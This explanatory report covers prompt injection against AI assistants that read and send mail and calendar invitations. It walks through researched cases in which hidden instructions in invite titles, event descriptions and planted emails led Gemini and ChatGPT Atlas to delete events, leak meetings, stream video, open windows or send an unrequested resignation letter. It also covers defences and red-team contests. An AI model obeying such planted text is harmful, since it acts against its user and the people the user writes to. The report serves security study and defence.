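# AI assistants that send email and calendar invitations in a user's name: approval, manipulation through incoming mail, and signed limits on authority

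## How an AI assistant sends mail and invitations as its user

An AI email assistant is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to a person's mail and calendar. It can find an old message, summarise a long exchange, write a reply and put a meeting into other people's calendars. It works from the user's account, so whatever it sends arrives under the user's name. Anthropic's Claude, for example, can search, read, send, reply to and forward Gmail messages, and create, change and delete calendar events, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. On 1 May 2026 Google opened a public preview of a server that lets developers connect AI assistants to its office services. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for linking language models to outside software.

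These assistants have a security problem that ordinary mail programs lack, because they read a stranger's email and then act, while a mail program only displays it. Anyone who knows the user's address can send the assistant text, and some will write text meant to steer it. How far they succeed depends on what the assistant is allowed to read and send. The easiest way to see this is to follow one request, "Reply to Sam and set up a meeting," from start to finish.

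### From the request to the sent message

The user first has to grant the assistant access to their account. Google, for example, shows a consent screen listing the permissions that the assistant's maker has requested. If the user agrees, Google issues the assistant's software a token, a string of characters that the software attaches to each later request in place of a password. The token expires after about an hour, but the software can also obtain a second token that renews it, so one consent can cover many later actions without the user signing in again.

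The model can access a mailbox only through tool calls, which are structured requests that the software around it carries out. To find Sam's message, the model calls a search tool with a filter such as Sam's address. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for Gmail, this tool returns at most 20 conversations unless the call asks for more. For each message it gives the sender, recipients, date, subject and a snippet of the body, and another tool fetches the full text. Gmail returns a whole conversation when one message in it matches, so a search for Sam's mail can also return other people's messages from the same conversation.

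All of this, including the emails, goes into the model's context, the text from which it produces its next output. The context already holds the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model then writes the reply and a new tool call that specifies the recipient, subject and body.

Products differ in whether the assistant can send a message or only draft it. In mid-2026, Google's *MCP Reference* listed a tool for creating a draft but none for sending it, so the user had to open the draft in Gmail and press send. Claude can send the message itself, and by default it asks the user first. Arcade, which supplies developers with ready-made connections, also offers a Gmail server that can send messages. In each case the message leaves from the user's account.

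Creating the meeting takes one more tool call. The model supplies a title, a start time and an end time, and it may add guests' addresses, a description, a location and links to files. The same call sends the invitations. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for Calendar gives "all" as the default for notifications, so every guest gets an email unless the call turns this off.

Even with notifications turned off, some emails might still go out, according to Google's *Events*, the reference for the underlying programming interface. Google (2018) had earlier announced that guests on other calendar systems would always get an email when someone creates, changes or deletes an event, because their copies had sometimes gone out of date. Developers also have a reason to leave notifications on, because Google warns that without them some guests may lose the event altogether. An invitation with a free-text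 description is effectively a message, so a rule that covers only email will miss it.

### Whose name the message carries

Email has long been able to show that one person wrote a message and another sent it. *Update to Internet Message Format to Allow Group Syntax* (Leiba, 2013) restates the rule that the "From" line names the author and the "Sender" line names whoever transmitted the message. If a secretary sends an email for a manager, the manager's address belongs in "From" and the secretary's in "Sender". If the author also sends the message, mail software should omit the "Sender" line.

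iCalendar, the standard format for exchanging calendar events, has an equivalent parameter for invitations called SENT-BY, which gives the address of someone acting on the organiser's behalf. Microsoft's Exchange mail system makes the same distinction in its permissions. Mail from a delegate with "send on behalf" permission shows both names, while mail from a delegate with "send as" permission shows only the mailbox owner's. For meetings, Microsoft documents a field for the display name of the delegate who sends the invitation.

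An assistant that works through the user's account usually leaves no such trace. "Sender" and SENT-BY each hold an address, and the assistant has no address of its own. It presents a valid token for the user's account, and the message goes out with the user in the "From" line and nothing in the "Sender" line. Under the rule that Leiba restates, a recipient should conclude that the author also sent the message. The rule's definition of an author includes a "system" responsible for the writing, so a reply that the assistant composed alone arguably has the wrong name in "From". But the definition was written in terms of mailboxes, and it doesn't fit well when a program uses someone else's mailbox.

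Calendar.help, an older scheduling service, avoided the ambiguity by writing to guests from its own address and signing as "Cal" (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, *Calendar.help*, 2017). Software did the steps it could, non-expert workers did most of the others, and scheduling experts handled unusual cases. In the largest field study, 178 people used the service to arrange 1,626 meetings.

*DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) specifies DKIM, the most relevant method of domain authentication here. The sending domain's server computes a hash, a short digest of the message's content, signs it with a private key and puts the signature in the message's header. The receiving server looks up the matching public key in the sending domain's public records and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the domain's owner accepts some responsibility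 for the message and that the signed content has not changed since it was signed. It does not identify the author or show why the author wrote the message.

Suppose a stranger's email manipulates the assistant into writing to Sam, and Gmail then signs the message. DKIM can expose a message that someone forged or altered outside the domain. This message came from the real account and domain, and nobody altered it on the way, so it correctly passes the check.

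### What an access scope permits

The permissions on the consent screen are access scopes. Each scope specifies a type of data and what an application may do with it. The table summarizes the main scopes for mail and calendars from Google's developer documentation for Gmail and Calendar.

| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | Read messages and settings |
| `gmail.send` | Send email for the user |
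| `gmail.compose` | Manage drafts and send email |
| `gmail.modify` | Read, write and send email, but not delete it permanently at once |
| `mail.google.com` | All of the above, plus immediate permanent deletion |
| `calendar.events` | View and edit events on all the user's calendars |
| `calendar` | View, edit, share and permanently delete calendars |

None of the Gmail scopes limits the recipient, the subject or the number of messages. An application with `gmail.send` can send the same message to one person or to a hundred strangers. Google's quotas cap traffic, but the user does not choose them. The closest thing to a condition is a scope for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail. It allows sending only while the user is interacting with the add-on, but it does not restrict who receives the message.

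The scopes are also coarser than the tools that developers build on them. For its Gmail server, which had no sending tool, Google tells developers to request `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`, and the second scope includes permission to send. Only the list of tools kept an assistant on that server from sending mail, and other software with the same token could send through Gmail's ordinary programming interface. A user could not tell from the consent screen which of these cases applied. To create any calendar event, an application needs a scope such as `calendar.events`, which also lets it edit existing events. Neither calendar scope in the table can limit an application to inviting Sam to one particular meeting.

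Google sorts its Gmail scopes by risk and treats reading mail as riskier than sending it. It classes `gmail.send` as "sensitive" and `gmail.readonly` as "restricted", the stricter category, where an application that stores the data on its servers must also pass a security assessment. The categories are based on how much of the user's data an application can reach, and an application that can only send can't read the user's mail.

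### Prompt injection and the three capabilities

Prompt injection is text in an email or other material that gets an assistant reading it to follow the text's author instead of the user. Google calls this "indirect prompt injection" when the text arrives through outside material, and warns that hidden instructions in emails and documents can let an attacker change, steal or delete the user's data.

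The difficulty comes from how a language model takes in text. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and Sam's email as one long sequence and predicts what should come next. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the user's words more weight than words from a search result. But the markers are part of the same input, and the weighting is learned and can fail on unfamiliar text. Language models lack the built-in separation that largely solved a similar problem in databases, where a programmer can send the command and the data separately and the database will never run the data as a command.

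Training a model to ignore every request inside an email would not be enough either. If Sam writes "please send me the agenda and invite Priya", a user who asked the assistant to deal with Sam's email probably wants it to do both. The same sentence from a stranger might be an attempt to obtain a confidential document. The right response depends on who is asking, what the user intended and what the agenda contains, and the model has to infer much of this from the same text it should be wary of.

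The damage an injected instruction can do depends on what the assistant can read and whether it can send messages. An assistant that reads strangers' mail but has no private data and cannot send anything can at worst produce a misleading summary. If it also has private data, the attacker still cannot get that data out. If it can read private files and send messages but never sees text from outsiders, the attacker cannot give it instructions. But when an assistant has private data, reads strangers' text and can send messages, a single email can direct it to look up something confidential and mail it to an address the attacker chooses. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

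A mailbox gives an assistant two of the three capabilities, because it holds both private correspondence and mail from strangers. The third, a way to send information out, is hard to remove completely. An assistant that can only draft email may still be able to create a calendar event with guests, and Google's setup instructions for its servers include a scope for posting messages in Google Chat. Data theft is only one of the possible harms. Text from a stranger could also lead an assistant that can send messages to accept an offer or cancel a contract in the user's name, even if it has no access to private data.

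Google advises users to avoid having the assistant process email from unverified sources and to review every action it takes. The advice about sources is hard to reconcile with the product's purpose, since a large part of an email assistant's work is sorting mail from people the user doesn't know.

### Where a limit can go

One of the three places to set a limit along this path is what the assistant reads. A developer might let it open mail only from the user's contacts, which keeps strangers' text from reaching the model but also leaves their legitimate mail unread. This limit doesn't protect against mail from a contact whose account someone has taken over, or against a hostile passage that a contact forwards in good faith.

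Another safeguard is to require approval after the model proposes an action and before the software carries it out. The user can decide each time, after seeing the proposed message, or set a standing rule that allows a kind of action, forbids it or requires the software to ask first. A separate model can also review actions automatically and block those that look wrong. Any of these can stop a bad message even when the assistant is already following an attacker's instructions, provided that the person, rule or reviewing model can recognise the message as bad.

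The remaining safeguard is to limit the authority the assistant holds. Today this is mostly done through access scopes. A signed mandate, which is a cryptographically signed statement of what the assistant may do and until when, could be more precise. A limit works even if no one notices the manipulation, but only against actions outside the limit. An assistant that is allowed to write to Sam may still write the wrong thing to Sam. The user may be bound by that message under the legal rule of apparent authority, which depends on what the user's own conduct led Sam reasonably to believe.

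## Google Gemini: instructions hidden in a calendar invitation

Gemini, Google's AI assistant, answers questions about a user's mail, files and calendar, creates and deletes events, and can operate phone apps and home devices. In February 2025 three security researchers told Google that anyone who knew a user's email address could take control of Gemini with a calendar invitation. Their paper, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), describes 14 things an attacker could do this way, from deleting meetings to leaking mail. The researchers tested the attacks on the public versions of Gemini, but only in their own accounts.

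### From the invitation to the action

The attacker writes instructions into the title of an event and sends the user an invitation. Gemini doesn't read the title until the user asks something like "What are my next events?", which may be days later. It then fetches the events, and their titles enter its context together with the user's question. The model may then treat the attacker's text as an instruction. Attackers can also put instructions in the subject line of an email or the name of a shared document.

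In the version of Gemini that Nassi and colleagues tested, a central model called the orchestrator planned the work and assigned parts of it to specialised agents, such as one for Calendar and one for smart-home devices. An agent could not start another agent, and its context stayed private, which should have limited the damage. But the Calendar agent had to return its findings, including event titles, to the orchestrator, so the attacker's text reached the one component that could start all the others.

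Many of the attacks had a second delay. Gemini listed the day's events as usual and took the harmful action only when the user replied, for instance to say thank you. A user whose window then opened would have little reason to suspect an invitation from the week before. Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack because it requires an action from the user, but one that most people take several times a day.

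### Why calendars are exposed

An event can appear in a calendar before the user has accepted the invitation or even seen it. Depending on its settings, Google Calendar adds all invitations, only those from known senders, or only those the user has answered by email. The known-senders option dates from July 2022. Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) defines known senders as people who are in the same company domain, are in the user's contacts or have dealt with the user before.

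Sources disagree about the default setting. Brown University's *How to Prevent Spam Events on Your Google Calendar* lists it as "From everyone", and Techlicious reported the same in June 2026. But according to ABC7 Chicago's *Scammers mimic Google invites with phishing links to deceive and defraud* (2026), Google automatically turns on the known-senders setting for new consumer accounts. Older accounts are probably more exposed unless their owners have changed the setting.

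The stricter setting doesn't block every attack. Nassi and colleagues point out that the attacker may be a spouse, boss or colleague, whom Calendar would normally treat as known. Invitations from unknown senders also still arrive as emails, and the researchers launched some of their attacks from email subject lines. They also suspect that Google discourages people from using the setting by warning that it may let senders tell they are not in the user's contacts.

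A calendar usually shows only the first few words of an event's title, and few people open every event to read the rest, but Gemini processes the full text of whatever it retrieves. Scammers already use calendars to target people. Techlicious describes a Google warning about calendar events disguised as subscription receipts, each with a large sum and a phone number to call.

### The fourteen scenarios

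Nassi and colleagues tested Gemini's web and mobile apps, as well as Google Assistant, a voice assistant that by then ran on Gemini. They sorted the scenarios into five classes and rated the risk of each scenario.

| Class | Scenarios, with risk rating before any new defences |
|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning: the text affects one conversation | Abusive replies (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
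| Long-term memory poisoning: Gemini saves the text for later conversations | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse: text in the calendar triggers a calendar action | Deleting or adding events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation: text in the calendar triggers a different agent | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation: the text makes Gemini open an app on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), leaking meetings (very high), leaking mail (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical) |

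In the spam experiment, the user asked about upcoming meetings and then thanked Gemini, which replied by advising the user to invest in a crowdfunding project and linking to it. In another experiment, the user asked for the week's events and Gemini deleted one of them at random. The app attacks worked only on Android, where Gemini could open other applications. One invitation made Gemini join the attacker's Zoom call, and the phone began streaming video of the user.

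The leaks were narrower than their names suggest. Gemini opened a web address with the stolen text attached, and the attacker's server recorded the request. The text was the titles of six meetings in the calendar experiment and the subject of one email in the mail experiment. But a subject line can be confidential, and the method is not limited to subject lines. Gemini did not have to send any mail to leak the data, so removing an assistant's sending tool does not prevent this kind of leak if the assistant can still open a browser.

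The paper describes experiments for 11 of the 14 attacks. Its disinformation claim relies on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, and its phishing and worm claims are inferences from attacks that did work. The experiments show that an ordinary invitation could produce these results, but the paper gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how often it would.

### How the risk score works

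The researchers adapted their scoring from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They graded each attack's financial, operational, safety and privacy harm from negligible to critical and used the worst of the four grades as its impact. For likelihood, they scored six factors from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack, and averaged them. A grid then combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

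Take the leaked mail. By the paper's definitions the attack scores as follows:

- equipment: 3, because a laptop is enough
- expertise: 2, for someone with a computing degree
- window of opportunity: 3, because the attacker can strike at any time
- knowledge: 2, because the attacker must know the user's address
- preparation time: 3, for less than a day
- user interaction: 2, because the user only has to ask a common question

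The average is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". Stolen mail has a critical privacy impact, so its risk on the grid is critical. Deleting an event is just as likely, but the user can easily restore the event, so the impact is minor and the risk is medium.

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, but their list has four rated critical, two very high and four high, which is 10 of 14, or 71%. More importantly, the six factors they use to decide whether an attack is "likely" all describe how easy it is to attempt, and none measures how often Gemini follows the hidden instructions.

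The researchers then estimated the risk with five defences in place. Two of these separate the agents from one another and stop one action from setting off the next. A third checks inputs and outputs for warning signs such as offensive language, and a fourth asks the user to confirm operations that involve outside data. The fifth runs the request with and without the outside material and asks the user to confirm if the results differ. With all five, the estimated risk is medium for six of the 14 threats, low for four and very low for four.

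These figures are the researchers' judgement of defences they proposed, and they did not test the ones Google built. They assumed that an attacker would now need a cluster of specialised computers, a doctorate-level grasp of AI, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. These assumptions lower the average factor score to 7/6, or about 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack stops being "unlikely". One more point on any factor would put all six medium threats back at high. The researchers left a cancel button with a countdown out of the estimate because it puts the burden on the user, but several of the defences they counted end in a confirmation request, which also puts the burden on the user.

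### What Google changed

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. In a statement that the researchers printed with the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the attacks had worked on its live product. Google also said that it had "fixed these issues" and listed three main measures.

The first is user confirmation, which Google extended to risky operations on mail, calendar and files, to actions that cross from one application to another, and to control of devices. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) gives deleting calendar events as an example. Gemini finds the events, lists them and waits for the user's approval. A confirmation like this could have stopped Gemini from deleting the meeting or opening the window. It can't prevent spam or abuse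 in Gemini's reply, because there Gemini takes no action that the user could refuse.

Link handling covers part of that gap. Gemini checks web addresses against Google's list of dangerous sites and removes suspicious ones from its answers to guard against phishing and leaks through the browser. It also does not load images from outside addresses, which attackers can also use to get data out.

Detection is the broadest of the three. Separate models, which Google calls content classifiers, scan emails and files for malicious instructions and remove the affected material before Gemini answers. In principle this could stop all 14 scenarios, if the classifier detects the instructions. Google also surrounds outside content with reminders to the model to keep to the user's task, and it notifies users when a defence is triggered. The company reran the original attacks with many variations and reported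 that its defences withstood them, but published no rates.

Gavish (2026), who works on Google's AI security team, describes the company's later defenses in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. A central policy engine now controls confirmations, link handling and which tool calls may follow one another, so Google can block a new attack by changing a setting instead of retraining a model. Google also generates variants of each newly discovered attack and uses them to retrain its classifiers and Gemini. Gavish writes that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", and reports that attacks now succeed less often but gives no figure.

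### A calendar event as a way out

A report from the security company Miggo, covered in SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (19 January 2026), supports what he said. Miggo's researchers put their instructions in an event's description, whereas Nassi and colleagues had used the title. When the user asked an ordinary question about their schedule, Gemini summarised the user's meetings for a particular day, including private ones. It then created a new event with the summary in its description and gave the user a harmless answer.

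The data leaked through the new calendar event, without Gemini sending an email or opening a web address. According to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026), Miggo found that the attacker could see the event "in many enterprise calendar configurations". The leak depends on how the user shares the calendar, since Google does not show event details to people who can only check when someone is free. A colleague is the most plausible attacker, because Calendar's known-senders setting accepts invitations from anyone in the same company domain and many companies let employees see one another's events.

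SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reported that Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it. Miggo's report came out seven months after Google had described its layered defences. Link checks had nothing to examine because, as Android Authority noted, the attack did not rely on suspicious links. The attack was also harder to detect because it asked Gemini to summarise a day's meetings and put the summary in an event. Miggo described the wording as plausible for a user's own request, but harmful once Gemini acted on it with its permissions.

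The case also shows that it is risky to treat creating an event as a minor action, because other people may read the event before the user deletes it. This risk is easy to overlook because creating an event looks harmless and easy to reverse, whereas deleting one destroys something and is an obvious candidate for a confirmation request.

### How Gemini now confirms sending and scheduling

Google's confirmation steps differ between versions of Gemini. Google lists reading mail and managing events among the abilities of the ordinary Gemini app, but not sending mail. Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* describes an "Undo" button that appears after an action, and warns that the button cannot recall an email already sent to an event's guests. The app cannot invite people to events, which blocks the most direct way to send information out through a calendar. It can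 still write a new event's description, the field that Miggo's attack used.

In Google's office programs, Gemini can also send email and schedule meetings for users from a document or a chat, according to *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026), Google's announcement of 9 September. Before either action, Gemini shows a preview card on which the user can review, edit and confirm the details. In a case like Miggo's, the card would give the user a chance to notice an unrequested event before anyone else could read it. That works only if the card shows the event's description and the user reads it, and experiments on how people review such requests give reason for doubt.

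In May 2026, Google launched Gemini Spark, an agent that works through longer tasks in the background. It can reply to and forward email, answer invitations and schedule events. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) shows that by July the company was extending it from its most expensive subscription to a cheaper one in the United States. Google told CBS News that Spark needs permission before "high-stakes actions" such as sending emails (*Why Google's Gemini Spark AI agent could be a game changer*).

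In its help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Google says Spark is "designed to" ask before it sends communications or modifies data, but that its safeguards do not guarantee protection. Google calls the user's active supervision the most important defence. However, Spark can run tasks on a schedule, and Google warns that a user who is offline at the time may be unable to stop an unintended action.

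## ChatGPT Atlas: a resignation letter the user never asked for

Most of the defences Google described for Gemini operate outside the model, filtering what it reads and checking what it does. OpenAI's published work has focused more on training the model itself to resist hostile instructions. Its best-known example involves ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser launched in October 2025. In Atlas's agent mode, the model could view pages, click and type in the user's own browser, so it could open the user's webmail and send messages.

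OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, published on 22 December 2025, demonstrates an attack on this agent. A planted email in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as authoritative and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply.

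OpenAI's own attack-finding software discovered this attack in an internal test, and the company used it to strengthen Atlas. OpenAI says in the same post that agents are "designed to ask" before certain consequential actions, including sending an email. It does not say whether the agent asked the user to confirm the letter before sending it, so the demonstration doesn't show whether a confirmation request failed or never appeared. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that after the update, the agent noticed the planted instructions and asked the user how to proceed.

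The attack caused harm by sending a message in the user's name to someone likely to act on it, without stealing any data. OpenAI has since dropped Atlas, though the method that found the attack is still in use. TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* gives 9 August 2026 as the product's last day and reports that the browser moved into the ChatGPT desktop app.

### How an attacker model found the attack

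OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser agent. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. The attacker model could send a draft attack to a simulator, which ran the agent as if it had come across the draft during a real task and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model used that record to revise the draft, and repeated the process several times before submitting a final version.

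A record of the agent's reasoning is far more useful than a pass-or-fail result because it can show where an attempt went wrong. OpenAI does not release these records to outside users, and it hopes this advantage will let it find attacks before criminals do.

Reinforcement learning suits the problem because an attack often succeeds only at the end of a long task. OpenAI says most earlier automated testing found simple failures, such as a single unintended tool call, while its attacker model could steer an agent through tens or hundreds of steps. The model also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

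### Training the agent on the results

When the attacker model finds a new kind of attack that works, OpenAI trains an updated agent to ignore it, prioritizing the attacks that currently succeed. The December update put an agent trained this way into Atlas for all users. The company also uses the records to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model. It can also imitate techniques from real attacks and feed them into the same loop.

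In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) described a stronger attacker model, also called GPT-Red. The model trained alongside a varied group of defending models, so each side faced an improving opponent. *GPT-Red*, by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), explains how a round works. The training system picks a task, a defender and a place where a realistic outsider could insert text, such as one search result. GPT-Red tests draft attacks on the defender and submits one. It earns a reward if the attack succeeds, unless automatic checks find that it changed something such an outsider could not. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, since otherwise it could win by refusing to do anything.

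In a copy of an earlier public contest, GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version.

OpenAI still does not guarantee that Atlas will resist prompt injection. It wrote in December that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging" and that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Atlas's resistance is learned rather than set by a fixed rule, so attackers can keep looking for text that gets past it. Even after the GPT-Red work, Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

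OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which also persist. The Decoder calls this misleading, because scams exploit human weaknesses while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI, not its users, has to fix. The Decoder is right about the cause, but that doesn't settle whether training can make successful attacks rare enough to tolerate. Answering that requires measuring how often attacks succeed.

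### The evidence that training works

OpenAI's latest figures show a steep fall in the failure rate for indirect attacks, such as planted emails, which are the relevant kind for a mailbox. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive in the user's own messages, but 3.77% of indirect ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's successor resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, a failure rate of 0.21%.

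Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the strongest comparative result. In July 2026, a testing company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios 10 times each, for a total of 720 attempts. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. The company tested the Claude models with and without auto mode, in which a separate model reviews actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol in two modes of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

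| Model and mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models without that safeguard | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

The second row is the best evidence for training. If the average covers the same three Claude models, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. There was no reviewer, so most of the protection must have come from the models themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol depended more on review, with successes falling from 137 without it to 42 with it.

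Anthropic commissioned the evaluation, but Trajectory Labs did not share the scenarios with it. The attacks had been optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were not adapted to the models under test. The evaluation covered coding agents with a browser, not mail connectors, and left out the safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI has since released a new version of its automatic review.

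Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it looks. When *n* independent trials produce no success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level, or 0.4% for 720 trials. But ten runs of the same scenario are likely to turn out alike. If they always did, the test would amount to 72 trials, and the limit would be about 4%. A few weeks after Anthropic published the result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked in most of his tries, according to Simon Willison's Weblog (2026).

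In a public challenge closer to the situation of an email assistant, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email a test assistant built with the open-source program OpenClaw and make it reveal a secret. According to Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against obeying emails. Willison took the result as a sign that training has made attacks much harder, but advised against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

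The same model did far worse in other settings. VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6 ranging from 0% to 78.6%, depending on what the model was operating and how many attempts the attacker had. A rate measured in one setting may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in another.

### What a small rate means for an inbox

An attacker can send many emails, and only one has to work. If each hostile email succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* emails succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

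| Success rate per email | 10 emails | 100 emails | 1,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (Claude models without auto mode) | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra, indirect attacks) | 2.1% | 19% | 88% |
| 5.83% (GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review) | 45% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

At a 0.09% success rate, one hostile email a day gives a 28% chance of at least one success in a year. These figures are illustrations, since none of the three rates comes from a real inbox and most hostile mail is cruder than the attacks in these tests.

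Measured results show that the independence assumption can exaggerate the risk. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes success rates for indirect attacks on Opus 5 in one benchmark: 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with the 3.0% within 15 that the formula predicts. For the older Opus 4.8, the single-attempt rate was 0.5% and the rate within 15 was 5.5%, compared with a predicted 7.2%. The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so further attempts on a hard one add little to the success rate.

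Adaptive attackers break the assumption in the other direction, because they learn from each failure, so each new attempt is more likely to succeed. Wallace and colleagues tested this by giving an attacker model a fixed number of queries. The model either made independent attempts or saw each result and revised its attack. Revision produced more successes for the same number of queries, and the advantage grew as the number of queries increased.

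An attacker's failed attempts need not reach the victim's inbox. In another of OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included cancelling another customer's order. A user whose attacker has practised this way might receive only one well-tested email, so counting hostile messages in the inbox would badly understate the risk.

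### Newer tests on agents that read mail

OpenAI has since tested adaptive attacks by email. On 29 September 2026 it introduced dots, agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra and follow up by email, text message and chat. In the first test, the agent received 500 emails in each of 100 simulated runs, and 166 of the 500 were attacks by an internal version of GPT-Red. The attacker model had information about the agent's tools and its policy on when to ask for confirmation. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In the second test, the attacker model refined one email at a time in response to what the agent did, and it failed in all 2,638 valid attempts.

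These results apply most closely to email assistants, and the second test partly addresses the objection about adaptive attackers. However, OpenAI built both the attacker and the model under attack, and it had trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach. An attacker using different methods might do better. Human testers did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It says it is still working on known vulnerabilities, but that most attacks required extensive preparation and either very permissive requests or advanced techniques.

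One manipulated assistant could also attack others. OpenAI disclosed in September that agents in its simulations had copied planted instructions into their own emails and files (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). The company saw no effect outside the simulations.

### OpenAI's advice on requests and confirmations

Alongside the Atlas demonstration, OpenAI advised users to limit the agent's access to sites where they are logged in, check confirmation requests carefully and give specific instructions. It warned against requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because hostile text can more easily influence an agent that has wide latitude.

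The first recommendation helps little with email, since the agent has to be logged in to read it. The evidence on narrow requests is mixed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack from 2025 that worked in half of tests when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every relevant source. That request was broad, but the Atlas attack worked even though the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI says specific instructions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

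Whether the user is asked to confirm an action also depends partly on the model. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to stop and ask, and trains them to follow it. In tests on realistic office tasks, the policy reduced the rate of unauthorized external communication from 12.9% to 8.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 1.7% to 1.4% for Astra. Because the model can still fail to ask, the policy is a weaker safeguard than surrounding software that holds every message until the user approves it.

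By March 2026 OpenAI was arguing that developers should also limit the damage when manipulation succeeds, much as a company caps the refunds a customer service worker can give. One of its measures, Safe Url, is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. The check is aimed at leaks, and a resignation letter to the user's own chief executive would probably contain little for it to detect.

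## LLMail-Inject: 461,640 attempts to make an email assistant send a message

LLMail-Inject was a public contest in which outsiders wrote the attacks and knew which defence protected each target. In most of the tests OpenAI has published, by contrast, the company built both the attacker and the target. Microsoft ran the contest with researchers from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and ETH Zurich. The organisers' paper, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), reports that 839 people made 461,640 attempts in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Researchers still use the published records to test new defences.

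The contest simulated a user whose assistant could read incoming mail and had one tool, for sending email. A participant emailed the user and succeeded if the assistant then sent a message the user had not requested, with the required recipient and content. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), the four scenarios differed in how many emails the assistant read at once, where the attacker's email appeared among them and whether the assistant retrieved that email by default. In some, the attacker also had to extract data from the inbox.

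Participants could not read the assistant's answers. The grand prize winner pointed out that a real attacker could, by testing the attack on their own account first. But a real attacker often won't know which defences a product uses.

### Four defences and their combination

Each target had one of five protections:

- Spotlighting marks off the text of incoming emails and tells the model not to follow instructions inside the marks.
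- Prompt Shields is a text classifier, a model trained on examples to score how likely a text is to be an attack.
- A model acting as judge reads the email and decides whether it contains an attack.
- TaskTracker compares the assistant's internal activity before and after it reads the emails. A large change suggests "task drift", meaning that the model has taken up a task the user didn't set.
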